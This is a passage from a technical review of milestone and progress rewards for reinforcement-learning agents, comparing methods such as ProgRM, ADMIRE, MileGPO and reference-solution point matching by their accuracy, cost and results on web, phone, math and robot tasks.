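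To keep training fast, the researchers added errors to the correct lists at the rates they had measured instead of calling the language models again. The agents still learned in most cases, and more accurate lists generally led to faster learning. But in one large environment, the least accurate model's lists worked best. The researchers suggest this model's wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent and gave it easier practice.

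The best weight depended on how accurate the lists were. Agents could be trained with a high weight on subgoals when the lists were over 90 percent accurate, but high weights made training impractical in the hardest maze, where fewer than half of the subgoals were correct. A weight of 0.2 was the best compromise across environments, similar to the 0.3 that worked best for MiRA. A developer who can't measure the accuracy of the lists would do better to start with a low weight.

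These errors were random, as in the BEACON experiments, so the results don't cover a planner that makes the same mistake in every list, such as always assuming the web form.

The study also compared rewarding subgoals with only showing them to the agent. Agents that saw the subgoals but were not rewarded for reaching them failed to learn in the four environments with the longest gaps between rewards. Agents that were rewarded without seeing the subgoals learned almost as well as those that had both. Developers can therefore use a planner during training and leave it out afterwards. MiRA's finished agent also runs without the lists or the progress model.

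### What the lists and the checking cost

Kim and colleagues published prices for model judgments but not for writing lists. They estimated that scoring 1,000 instances, each with about 81,000 tokens of input, would cost $436 with GPT-4o, $44 with GPT-4o-mini and $4.67 with the 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd. Writing a list takes much less input, so it should cost well under the 44 cents GPT-4o costs per instance. Even at 44 cents each, 10,000 lists would cost about $4,400. At *ORCA*'s pace and pay, writing and verifying 10,000 items would take people 25,000 hours and cost $600,000. That figure includes writing the tasks, so the comparison overstates the difference, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that model-written lists are much cheaper.

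Checking milestones costs more than writing them because it happens at every step. Over six phases, MiRA could use up to 2,400 new tasks, and a typical attempt takes 11 actions. One attempt per task would therefore require up to 26,000 judgments but only 2,400 milestone lists. At Kim and colleagues' prices, the judgments would cost about $11,500 with GPT-4o and $120 with the small Web-Shepherd. A full MiRA training run takes about 580 hours of processor time, which would cost around $700 at the rental price in the same paper, so using a large model as the checker could cost many times more than the training. Human reviewers working at the pace of *SWE-Cycle*'s annotators would take 2,400 hours and cost about $58,000.

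People still have to do some work when a model writes the checklists. Annotators for Web-Shepherd's training data took a three-hour course, wrote tasks for 50 websites, recorded solutions and wrote programs to verify them. Project managers reviewed everything and discarded 15 percent, which left 851 tasks. GPT-4o then wrote checklists for these and for thousands of other instructions. A developer who uses an existing model as the planner avoids this work, but still needs some successful attempts to test whether the checklists fit.

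### Writing the checker as code

If a program can read the state of the environment, a language model can write the checker in advance along with the list. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robot arms. In a single interaction, GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", a function that determines which subtask the robot is on, and a function Φ that measures progress. Training needs no further calls to the language model. ELLM, by contrast, compared descriptions of the agent's actions with the planner's suggestions throughout training, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider too resource-intensive.

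The reward for each step is *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*), plus a bonus for success. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this form safe, and it includes the discount that MiRA leaves out. The paper's proof does not address the requirement that *Φ* be zero wherever an attempt can end, so the guarantee may not fully apply to robot tasks with a time limit.

An ablation shows that the form of the reward matters even when the list of subtasks stays the same. When the researchers rewarded the agent at each step with Φ itself instead of the change in Φ, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The agent was earning high rewards in attempts that failed. For example, a robot could hold an object close to its target. If its progress Φ there is 0.9, it earns 0.9 for every step it waits, which can add up to more than it would earn by finishing the task. When the reward is the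 change in Φ, waiting earns nothing.

In a rare comparison with a human-written reward, the researchers kept the subtask descriptions but replaced GPT-4o's progress reward with the one experts had written for each environment, and performance dropped significantly. On two of the hardest tasks, the full method succeeded almost every time, while the other methods stayed below 15 percent. These policies are small neural networks that control a robot arm, not language models, and the simulator gives the program exact positions. On a website, a program often has only the page to work with, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues have not tested their method outside robotics. The method would fit most naturally in environments like AppWorld, where a program can already inspect the apps' data after every turn.

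## Milestones extracted from demonstrations

A demonstration records a route that worked, not just one that a planner predicts will work. But it is hard to tell the necessary steps in a demonstration from detours, mistakes and habits.

### Bottlenecks and checkpoints

One approach is to find places that successful attempts pass through and failed attempts don't. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, called these places bottlenecks. In their simplest example, an agent must go through a doorway to get from one room to another. The doorway stands out if you count only the first visit to each place in each attempt. It doesn't stand out if you count every visit, because the agent spends most of its time wandering inside the rooms.

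McGovern and Barto's full method searches for the state that appears in the most successful attempts and the fewest failed ones. It ignores states near the start and the goal, because nearly every successful attempt contains them, and it accepts a state as a bottleneck only if the search keeps finding it as the agent makes more attempts. The agent made these attempts itself and used each bottleneck as a practice goal, but the same search could be run on recordings of other agents or people. McGovern and Barto acknowledged that the method would not suit every task. For example, if the rooms had two doorways, neither would appear in every successful attempt.

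In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) placed checkpoints along a single video of a person playing an Atari game. They put one every 16 frames, or about once a second, without trying to find the important moments. The agent earned 0.5 points when its screen looked similar enough to either of the next two checkpoints, so it could skip one checkpoint but not two in a row.

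In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent needs about 100 steps to reach the first reward. The agent averaged 37,233 points with the checkpoint rewards alone and 58,175 when it also received the game's own rewards, while an average human player scores 4,743. Checkpoints this dense leave the agent little freedom to choose its route. The researchers noted that the agent learned to time its jumps over an enemy better but still followed the expert's path.

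### How ProgRM finds key steps

*ProgRM* extracts a much shorter list, the longest common subsequence of several successful attempts at the same task. The shared steps must come in the same order in every attempt, but other steps can come between them. Suppose three attempts at the GitLab task went as follows, with adding the three users counted as one step.

| Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
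|---|---|---|
| Open the projects list | Open a help page | Open the projects list |
| Open the new-project page | Open the projects list | Open the new-project page |
| Enter the details | Open the new-project page | Enter the details |
| Create the project | Enter the details | Scroll down |
| Add the users | Create the project | Create the project |
| | Add the users | Add the users |

The algorithm compares attempts 1 and 2, then compares the result with attempt 3. All five steps of attempt 1 appear in the other two attempts, so they become the recipe. The algorithm removes the help page and the scrolling. It keeps the projects list because all three attempts happened to go through that page, although an agent could open the new-project page directly.

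The algorithm groups similar attempts before extracting recipes. It scores each pair of attempts by dividing the length of their longest common subsequence by the length of the shorter attempt, and every pair in a group must score above 0.6. Attempts 1 and 2 score 5/5 = 1. An attempt that used `git push`, made the project public and added the users would share only one of its three steps with attempt 1, so it would score 0.33 and go in a separate group with its own recipe.

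The recipe then provides progress labels for any attempt, including failed ones. A step in the attempt that matches position *k* in a recipe of *n* steps gets the label *k*/*n*, and a step that matches nothing keeps the previous step's label. If an agent opens the projects list, a help page and the new-project page, then enters the details and stops, its labels are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Because the labels depend on position in the recipe, an agent isn't penalized for skipping a step if it reaches a later one. An agent that goes straight to the new-project page gets 0.4 immediately, much as it would under Fu and colleagues' shortcutting rule. But labeling by position can also overrate a failed attempt. If an agent never created the project and added the three users to a different one, its last action might still match the end of the recipe and get a label of 1.

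The result also depends on what counts as the same step. *ProgRM* compares typed text by meaning and gives partial weight to waiting, but other actions have to match exactly. If two attempts open the same page with different buttons, the algorithm does not count this as a shared step. McGovern and Barto's method would find the shared step because it compares the places an agent reaches rather than the actions it takes.

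As in MiRA, a model learns from the labels to predict progress, and the agent's reward is the change in predicted progress after each step. Unlike MiRA's model, this one also learns from failed attempts.

### Extracted milestones compared with supplied ones

The demonstrations behind *ProgRM* came from language models, not human experts. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini made 7,725 attempts at tasks in the WikiHow phone app, such as finding an article and bookmarking it. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 31 percent of the test tasks, and GPT-4o-mini only 38 percent.

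WikiHow is one of the few phone environments that already reward intermediate milestones, so the researchers could train one progress model on extracted milestones and another on the environment's own. They also trained an outcome model, which predicts only success or failure. The table shows how the agents performed on 150 test tasks and how accurate the reward models were.

| Training | Tasks completed | Failed attempts that the reward model judged successful | Error in predicted progress |
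|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84 (56.0%) | – | – |
| Outcome model | 88 (58.7%) | 53% | 0.171 |
| Extracted milestones | 89 (59.3%) | 18% | 0.126 |
| Environment's milestones | 93 (62.0%) | 4% | 0.036 |

The agent trained on extracted milestones completed one more task than the agent trained with the outcome model and four fewer than the agent trained on the environment's milestones. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so these gaps could be due to chance.

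The reward models differ more clearly. The outcome model misclassified over half of its agent's failed attempts as successes, while the model trained on extracted milestones misclassified fewer than a fifth. The last column is less informative because it shows error measured against the environment's milestones, so a recipe with different but equally sensible key steps would count as wrong.

Some errors may have affected what the agents learned. When a task asked for a thumbs-up on an article, agents trained with the outcome model or extracted milestones sometimes gave a thumbs-down, and the reward models scored some of these attempts highly. But progress rewards reduced one common failure, in which the agent repeats useless actions such as scrolling.

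### Training with one reference solution

Progressive point matching, the method from Fu and colleagues that uses the shortcutting rule, needs only one reference solution per task. A language model turns the solution into a list of points, and another model judges which points each attempt has reached. The experiments use only math problems and puzzles, none of which require tools. They show how milestones from a single reference affect learning on long problems, but they don't test whether such milestones would help an agent navigate a website.

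GSM-Infinite generates math word problems of any chosen length. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems of three lengths. They divided the space for each attempt into four equal segments and rewarded the progress made in each, taking the reference points from the problem generator's solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
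|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| How likely the model's reasoning makes the reference solution | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Milestones, one score per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Milestones, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At length 8, the model succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes, and segment-level milestones do slightly worse than outcome training. At length 16, outcome training barely improves on the untrained model, while segment-level milestones raise its success rate to about 42 percent. At length 24, milestones help only if each segment gets its own score. Ma and colleagues similarly found that in AppWorld, crediting individual turns helped consistently, while adding progress to the total score did not.

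The gain at length 24 also depends on the outcome reward. When Fu and colleagues removed it and rewarded only milestones, the success rate fell from 19.1 to 6.3 percent, close to the untrained model's. They explain that the outcome reward teaches the model to format its answer correctly and finish within the available space.

Restoring GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation lowered the rate to 7.1 percent, below the 9.1 percent for outcome training. The researchers report no outcome-only run without this division, so some of the gain may come from removing the division rather than from the milestones.

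### Problems the model could not solve

Milestones should matter most when the model never succeeds. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 382 math problems that it had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. They limited attempts to 4,096 tokens during training and tested the model on the same problems with a limit of 16,384. The table shows the percentage of problems that the model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of eight.

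| Training reward | One attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Outcome only | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Outcome, with the start of the reference as a hint in half of the prompts | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Milestones, only in the reference's order | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Milestones in any order, without shortcutting | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Milestones in any order, with shortcutting | 3.5 | 14.8 |

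Outcome training changed nothing because only about 0.2 percent of attempts gave it a usable signal, compared with about 95 percent when milestones were used. Even so, the best version still failed more than 96 percent of single attempts. The researchers had removed problems that the model could not solve even with the first ten paragraphs of the reference solution. The gain would probably be smaller on a less selective set, because a reference was already known to help on the problems they kept.

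Requiring the reference's order removed almost all of the benefit. The effect of shortcutting is less certain. When the researchers doubled the training limit to 8,192 tokens, the single-attempt rate was 3.9 percent with shortcutting and 4.1 percent without it.

The results were mixed on problems the model could already solve fairly often. The researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter model on a broader set of math problems and tested it on questions from the 2025 AIME and HMMT competitions. The table shows the percentage solved in a single attempt.

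| Training | New problems from the training dataset | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.6 | 51.0 | 34.6 |
| Outcome only | 44.1 | 56.0 | 35.4 |
| Milestones | 45.9 | 53.5 | 37.9 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 26.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 |

Milestone training did 2.5 points worse than outcome training on AIME and 2.5 points better on HMMT. AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points there is less than one problem.

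Training a model to imitate the same references badly hurt its performance. The model still solved 61 percent of its training problems in at least one of eight attempts, more than any other model, which suggests that it memorized solutions instead of learning to find them. The references left out the exploratory reasoning that normally comes before a finished solution, and the researchers trained the model to produce them without thinking first, so the loss of that reasoning may explain some of the drop.

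Imitation is sometimes harmful, but in the WikiHow experiment it raised the base model's success rate from 31 to 56 percent. Reinforcement learning then added at most 6 percentage points in the main runs and 11 in a longer run that used the environment's milestones. The WikiHow demonstrations recorded the actions an agent has to take, whereas a finished proof leaves out most of the work of finding it.

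### Calibrating the judge

Milestones from a reference solution are useful only if the judge recognizes them in attempts that look different from it. Fu and colleagues tested this without human labels. They gave the model the first 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a reference solution and let it continue eight times from each point. The model should succeed more often when it starts with more of the solution, and the judge's average progress score should rise at the same rate.

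They used this test to choose the judge's instructions. The chosen version requires the judge to quote evidence for each point and to assess each point separately, even if an earlier step was wrong. Its scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rates, compared with 0.768 for a standard grading prompt. Ignoring ties, this means that the judge's scores and the success rates put about 93 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 88 percent for the standard prompt.

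The test covered only eight problems, and the researchers chose the prompt because it did well by this measure, so the judge may be less accurate on other problems. The test would also be harder to run for agents that use software, because each continuation has to start from the middle of a task, and *ProgRM* points out that phone simulators often can't restore an earlier state quickly.

Writing the points seems easier than judging them. On 32 GSM-Infinite problems of length 24, four language models each recovered 96 to 97 percent of the true points, and the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, did best. However, these solutions consist of explicit calculations, while a recording of someone using GitLab doesn't show why they opened each page.

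### One demonstration or several

A single demonstration doesn't show which steps were necessary and which were habits. Someone who opens the projects list before creating a project may have needed to, or may always start there. Finding the longest common subsequence doesn't help with only one recording, because the result is the whole recording, so every wrong turn counts as a key step.

A language model can use general knowledge to leave out obvious detours, but it still works from one example. Fu and colleagues prompt the model for points that test whether a solution "follows the same essential reasoning path as the reference solution". They then loosen this requirement with a shortcutting rule and by accepting the points in any order.

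The choice of demonstration also affects the result. Aytar and colleagues trained three agents on Montezuma's Revenge, each with checkpoints from a different player's video. All three cleared the first level, but one scored higher than the others.

More demonstrations help if the people or models that produce them have different habits. Suppose each demonstrator has an 80 percent chance of opening the projects list first, independently of the others. The chance that this step appears in every demonstration is 51 percent with three demonstrations and 11 percent with ten. Demonstrations from the same model are not independent, and if the model always opens the list, adding more of them will not remove the step.

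Comparing more recordings can also remove necessary steps. If the matching rule recognizes a necessary step in 90 percent of attempts, the step has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten comparisons. Grouping similar attempts reduces this loss, but an attempt alone in its group contributes all its steps to the recipe, including unnecessary habits.

Failed attempts can show that a step shared by every successful attempt isn't evidence of progress. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a state partly by how much more often attempts succeed if they visit it. If four of eight attempts succeed and all eight open the projects list, this part of the score is zero, because opening the list doesn't distinguish successes from failures. A longest common subsequence of the four successes would still include that step.

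Other parts of the score favor states that many successful attempts visit, so a shared habit can still earn some credit. Qian and colleagues found that identifying candidate milestones was not enough by itself and could introduce noisy credit, so they also check whether the action that led to a milestone did better than other actions from the same state.

Developers can also use a demonstration without rewarding its steps. The method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) starts the agent from states along a recorded game and rewards only the game score. Starting from these states makes distant rewards easier to reach. The paper argues that this method handles a flawed demonstration better than imitation does. The method needs an environment that can restart from any recorded state.

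### Other rewards from expert trajectories

Several recent methods build a reward from the whole expert trajectory instead of reducing it to a few milestones. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cuts expert solutions into steps and rewards the model for steps similar to the expert's. *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only when the agent's action matches the expert's.

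*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) compares states instead of actions and gives the agent more reward the closer it is to a state in the expert's recorded attempt. One version accepts any recorded state, while another compares only states from the same relative point in each attempt. If the expert's attempt has ten states and the agent's has five, this second version compares the agent's second state only with the expert's third and fourth. An agent that does the same things at a different pace could therefore get less reward.

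Inverse reinforcement learning avoids choosing a comparison rule in advance. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version for language-model agents that needs demonstrations but no outcome rewards. This method trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's actions from those of the agent's earlier policies, trains the agent to maximize that reward, and repeats both steps. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between training the reward model and the policy, but for reasoning problems. These methods could learn to ignore an expert's irrelevant habits, but they don't produce a list of milestones that a developer could inspect and correct.

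### What demonstrations cost

Human demonstrations become expensive when tasks are long. At *ORCA*'s rate of pay, recording a five-minute phone task would cost $2, while a 1.6-hour recording of the median *OSWorld 2.0* task would cost around $38. Three recordings for each of 10,000 such tasks would take 48,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, notes that reference solutions also become slower and more expensive to validate as tasks get longer.

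Developers can reduce the cost by having models produce the demonstrations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) found in *Go-Explore* that demonstrations generated automatically in a game simulator gave better results than human demonstrations had in earlier work. Hu and colleagues collected about 100 successful attempts at each of three simulated cooking tasks from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, kept the shortest, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on them. The agent completed 73 percent of burger tasks and Llama completed 53 percent, so a demonstrator can be worse than the agent it helps to train.

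The quality of the demonstrations still matters. Replacing half of the steps with worse ones that still completed the task lowered the agent's success rate on the burger task to 50 percent. The reward in this experiment penalizes any departure from the recorded action, so it depends heavily on each step being right. A method that keeps only the steps shared across demonstrations might be less sensitive to such errors, but the experiment does not test this.

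Checking can be quick once the milestones exist. The small reward models in *ProgRM* take 0.05 seconds per judgment, compared with 8.5 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasons before answering. Training a reward model took about 3 hours on eight processors, and training the agent took about 20 hours.

### Tasks without demonstrations

The less often a demonstrator succeeds, the more attempts it needs to produce a demonstration. A model that completes 38 percent of tasks, like GPT-4o-mini on WikiHow, needs about 8 attempts on average to produce three successes on a typical task. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time needs 300, and one that never succeeds produces no demonstrations. Models are therefore least likely to produce demonstrations for the tasks on which outcome rewards also fail.

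For tasks that neither model completed, *ProgRM* uses one successful attempt recorded by the researchers themselves. This gives every task a recipe, but the recipes for the hardest tasks each depend on a single recording, and the algorithm can't separate key steps from habits with only one recording.

Fu and colleagues instead dropped problems without a usable reference. They started with 3,509 competition-style problems and had Gemini 3 Flash write the solutions, points and prerequisite graphs. Of these problems, 2,287 (65 percent) had a solution that matched the known answer and a correctly formatted list and graph. The dropped problems included those that Gemini could not solve, so the remaining set is probably easier than the original.

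A learned progress model might be able to score attempts at tasks that have no demonstrations, because it needs only the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screen. *ProgRM* suggests the method would be most valuable in environments that lack well-annotated training tasks. But the researchers tested it only in the WikiHow app and acknowledge that it may not work as well elsewhere.

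## Human lists compared with lists drawn from the agent's own successes

The successful attempts an agent produces during training can replace demonstrations. Nobody has to record them, and the agent can already follow every route they contain. Zheng and colleagues use such attempts in ADMIRE, a training method for phone agents published in February 2026. They also trained agents on milestone lists written by people, using the same models, tasks and checker, so their paper contains one of the few direct comparisons of milestone sources.

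### How ADMIRE builds a list and gives credit

ADMIRE sets the rewards and works with several training algorithms. Zheng and colleagues trained the phone agents with GRPO. In each round, the agent makes eight attempts at each of four tasks. After the agent first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o reduces that attempt to a short list of essential steps. The list uses placeholders for details such as names and dates, so it covers every variant of the task.

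When the agent solves the task again, GPT-4o compares the new attempt with the milestone list. Its instructions are to keep the list unless the new attempt shows a simpler or more effective way. The list therefore describes only one route at a time. For example, if the agent finds the search bar and the list changes to include it, a later attempt that reaches the same result by scrolling can lose milestone credit.

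The checker, a text encoder called Sentence-BERT, turns each step's description and the next milestone into embeddings (lists of numbers). The step counts as reaching the milestone if the similarity between the two embeddings exceeds 0.75.

Credit differs between successes and failures:

- In a successful attempt, every step gets 1 for the outcome. A step that reaches a milestone also gets 0.3 times its similarity score.
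- In a failed attempt, every step gets 0.3 times the share of milestones that the attempt reached. A step that reaches a milestone gets a further 0.15 times its similarity score.

Suppose a list has four milestones and every match has a similarity of 0.8. In a successful attempt, ordinary steps get a reward of 1 and milestone steps get 1.24. In a failed attempt that reached two milestones, ordinary steps get 0.15 and milestone steps get 0.27. In a failed attempt that reached no milestones, every step gets 0. No step in a failed attempt can get more than 0.45, so the agent can't gain by collecting milestones instead of finishing the task.

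The algorithm then compares each step with the average of all steps in the group. Within a failed attempt, a useless tap gets the same base reward as a useful one, so the base reward mainly separates attempts that nearly succeeded from those that came nowhere close. Removing it hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. In AppWorld, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that adding an attempt's final progress to its score did not consistently help. The phone agents failed more than half of their AndroidWorld test tasks, so they may have benefited more from a reward that distinguished near misses from other failures.

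The weight starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1 percent per epoch (a pass of the training loop), reaching about 0.11 after 100 epochs. Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest a similar gradual reduction for MiRA, whose milestones are written in advance and can miss other successful paths. In ADMIRE, keeping the weight constant did no harm. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the updated lists still fit the agent late in training.

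### Human lists and updated lists

The agents trained on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated phone. The researchers also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks not used in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
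|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Human lists, fixed | 28.4 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| Lists from the 7B agent's training, fixed | 27.6 | 54.4 | – | – |
| Lists from the agent's own successes, updated | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that updated lists consistently beat fixed ones. Their explanation is that a human list may not match the agent's best route, and that as training changes that route, the agent stops reaching the later milestones on a fixed list. But on MobileMiniWob++, the 7B agent scored 1.9 points higher with human lists.

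On AndroidWorld, the agent with updated lists leads by 2.6 points for both models, or three tasks out of 116. Even in the most favorable case, where it solved every task the other agent solved and three more, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in four if the two lists were equally good.

The paper's other results suggest that scores can vary by more than three tasks for reasons unrelated to the list. In the main table, the 7B agent with outcome rewards completed 39.7 percent of tasks, or 46, but its results by difficulty add up to only 42. If these figures come from separate runs or tests, the same method varied by four tasks. The weight on milestones also matters about as much as the source of the list. With an initial weight of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the 7B agent with updated lists completed 63.3 percent of MobileMiniWob++ tasks, slightly more than the agent with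 human lists.

The human lists also stayed fixed while the agent's lists changed, so the comparison varies both the source of the lists and whether they were updated. As a partial check, the 3B agent was trained once on fixed human lists and once on fixed lists that GPT-4o had distilled during the 7B agent's training. The human lists led by one task on AndroidWorld, so the two sources were practically equal without updating. Any real advantage of ADMIRE's lists may therefore come from updating them or fitting them to the particular agent, rather than from having a model write them. An experiment in which people revised their lists during training could separate these explanations.

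The human lists were also unusual because the annotators received the same instructions as GPT-4o, which ask for the essential steps of a successful attempt, in order, with details replaced by placeholders. The annotators were probably summarizing an attempt too, and the instructions didn't let them write end-state conditions like those in *OSWorld 2.0* or list alternative routes. The checker then applied its strict order to their lists. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can summarize attempts this way about as well as people can, but it doesn't show how ADMIRE would compare with checkpoints that people designed to accept any valid route.

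### Tasks that never get a list

The share of training tasks with a milestone list in ADMIRE grew as the agent improved, from 83.8 percent by epoch 100 to 89.7 percent by epoch 200 and 92.7 percent at the end.

The agent never solved the other 7 percent of tasks, so those tasks never got a milestone list, and the agent received neither milestone credit nor an outcome signal from them. If an agent solves a task 1 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8 percent chance of containing a success, so getting the first list takes about 13 groups on average. With a human-written list, the agent could earn credit from the first attempt.

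The weight on milestones decays from 0.3 to about 0.04 by epoch 200, so a list that first appears then has little influence. The tasks that need the most help therefore get their milestones last and at the lowest weight. This is a reason to drop the decay, especially since it brought no clear benefit.

*StainFlow* (2026), which uses ADMIRE as a baseline for its own phone-agent rewards, raises two further problems with lists drawn from the agent's successes. The lists may be incomplete or inaccurate when early successes are few, and later they may still miss real progress made through shortcuts, other entry points or a different order of actions.

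Even after a task has a list, the agent often still has plenty to learn. The agents had solved over nine-tenths of the training tasks at least once, but the 7B agent completed only 44 percent of AndroidWorld tasks when tested. It could apparently do many tasks occasionally but not reliably, and ADMIRE has a list for each of those. The gain on the hardest tasks was small in absolute terms. The 7B agent completed 19.0 percent of them with ADMIRE, 9.5 percent with outcome rewards and 14.3 percent before training, which is consistent with four, two and three tasks out of 21.

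### What the updated lists cost and how accurate they are

ADMIRE took an average of 188 seconds per epoch, 12.7 percent more than training on outcomes alone. Having GPT-4o judge the usefulness of every step took 388 seconds, 132.8 percent more than the same baseline. Over 150 epochs, ADMIRE added about 53 minutes and the step judge about nine hours.

The difference comes from how often each method calls the large model. A round of training has 32 attempts of up to 20 steps, so the step judge may make up to 640 judgments. ADMIRE calls GPT-4o at most once for each of the four tasks and uses Sentence-BERT for the checking.

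This checker is faster than a large model but makes more mistakes. The researchers labeled 500 pairs of milestones and action descriptions by hand. Sentence-BERT classified 81.3 percent correctly in 11 seconds, while GPT-4o classified 85.4 percent correctly in 780 seconds. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.75 because it worked best on these same pairs, so accuracy on new pairs may be a little lower.

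Zheng and colleagues argue that checking milestones in order makes the credit more precise, since a step can't match a milestone until all the earlier ones have been matched. But if the checker misses a milestone and no later step matches it, the agent gets no credit for the rest of the list. Suppose a list has four milestones, the checker recognizes each one 81 percent of the time, and the agent gets one chance at each. A perfect attempt would get credit for all four only 43 percent of the time.

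The checker also compares only text. The step judge's instructions include an example where the description says the agent tapped "Add", but the screenshot shows it tapped "Delete". A judge with the screenshot can reject this step, but Sentence-BERT would accept it if "tap Add" were the next milestone.

Human experts rated the final lists at 4.42 out of 5 on average and gave 87.7 percent of them a 4 or a 5. Fewer than 5 percent got the lowest score, which was for lists with invented screen elements or steps in reverse order. The criteria covered accuracy, order and level of detail, but not whether other good routes would earn credit under a list. Such ratings may also be weak evidence of how useful a list is in training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's own checklists got high ratings but barely improved its scoring.

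### Finding milestones without a language model

MileGPO, a method by Qian and colleagues that appeared in August 2026, doesn't use a model to write the list. It merges eight attempts at a task into a graph, where points are states, such as web pages, and arrows are the actions that led from one state to another. This works only if different attempts visit the same states. In WebShop and ALFWorld, about 74 percent of actions started from a state that more than one attempt had visited.

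The first stage gives each state that appears in a successful attempt the score

max(*p*(*v*) − *p̄*, 0) + *m*(*v*) + 0.25 *C*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the success rate of attempts that visited state *v*, *p̄* is the success rate of the whole group, *m*(*v*) is the share of successful attempts that visited *v*, and *C*(*v*) measures how well connected the state is in the graph.

Suppose four of eight GitLab attempts succeed. Three of the successes and none of the failures open the new-project page, so that page scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, plus up to 0.25 for connections. The projects list, which all eight attempts open, still scores 0 + 1 = 1, plus its score for connections.

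A second stage corrects for such shared habits with local checks. It compares the action that led to each state with the alternatives and assesses whether the action brought the agent closer to the goal. The method also marks a state as a "trap" if it appears only in failed attempts and either the agent keeps returning to it or several failures share it. An action that moves the agent towards a trap gets less credit.

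The table compares versions of the method with GiGPO and GraphGPO, which use no milestones. GiGPO was also a baseline for BEACON, and GraphGPO gives credit according to a state's distance from the goal. Qian and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in every case.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 76.2 |
| GraphGPO | 91.5 | 74.8 |
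| MileGPO, all candidates weighted equally | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| MileGPO, candidates weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| MileGPO, with local checks | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Without weighting or checks, automatically found milestones did slightly worse than no milestones. The full method scored 3.1 points higher than GraphGPO on ALFWorld, or about four of the 134 test tasks, but each method was trained only once. On WebShop, the full method scored 78.6 percent, no better than the 78.65 percent that GraphGPO's developers reported for it.

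MileGPO adds almost no computation, but it builds a new graph for each group of attempts and keeps no list from earlier rounds. If all eight attempts in a group fail, it produces no milestones, even if the agent solved the task in an earlier round. By the paper's formulas, such a group can produce only traps, and only from states that the agent revisits. ADMIRE can still use its stored list in that case.

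Qian and colleagues did not train an agent on human milestones. Their 94.6 percent on ALFWorld can't be fairly compared with the 91.4 percent that Wang, Yan and colleagues reached with hand-written rules and a model of the same size, because MileGPO's agent had 50 steps per task instead of 30 and the two methods turn milestones into credit differently. The training algorithm also heavily affects results. When Zheng and colleagues tried ADMIRE on ALFWorld, it reached 78.1 percent with GRPO and 87.5 percent with DAPO, a newer algorithm. Differences of this size would obscure any effect of the milestone source.

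### Labeling each attempt afterwards

People and models can also define milestones together. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which people decide once for each environment what kinds of requirements a task can have and which kinds depend on others. After an attempt, a language model identifies that task's requirements and marks the steps at which the agent met, broke or repaired one. It can do this for failed attempts, so the agent doesn't need to have already succeeded at the task.

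In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent has to buy a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price. The size and scent requirements depend on the product type, but the price requirement does not. If the agent has met all four requirements, its progress is 1. If it then switches to body wash, it loses the credit for product type. It keeps 37 percent of the credit for size and for scent, because each is one link away from the broken requirement, and all of the credit for price. Progress falls to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 = 0.43. Going back to the lotion restores the lost credit if the size and scent are still right. Each step's reward is the change in progress, usually capped at 0.3 in either direction.

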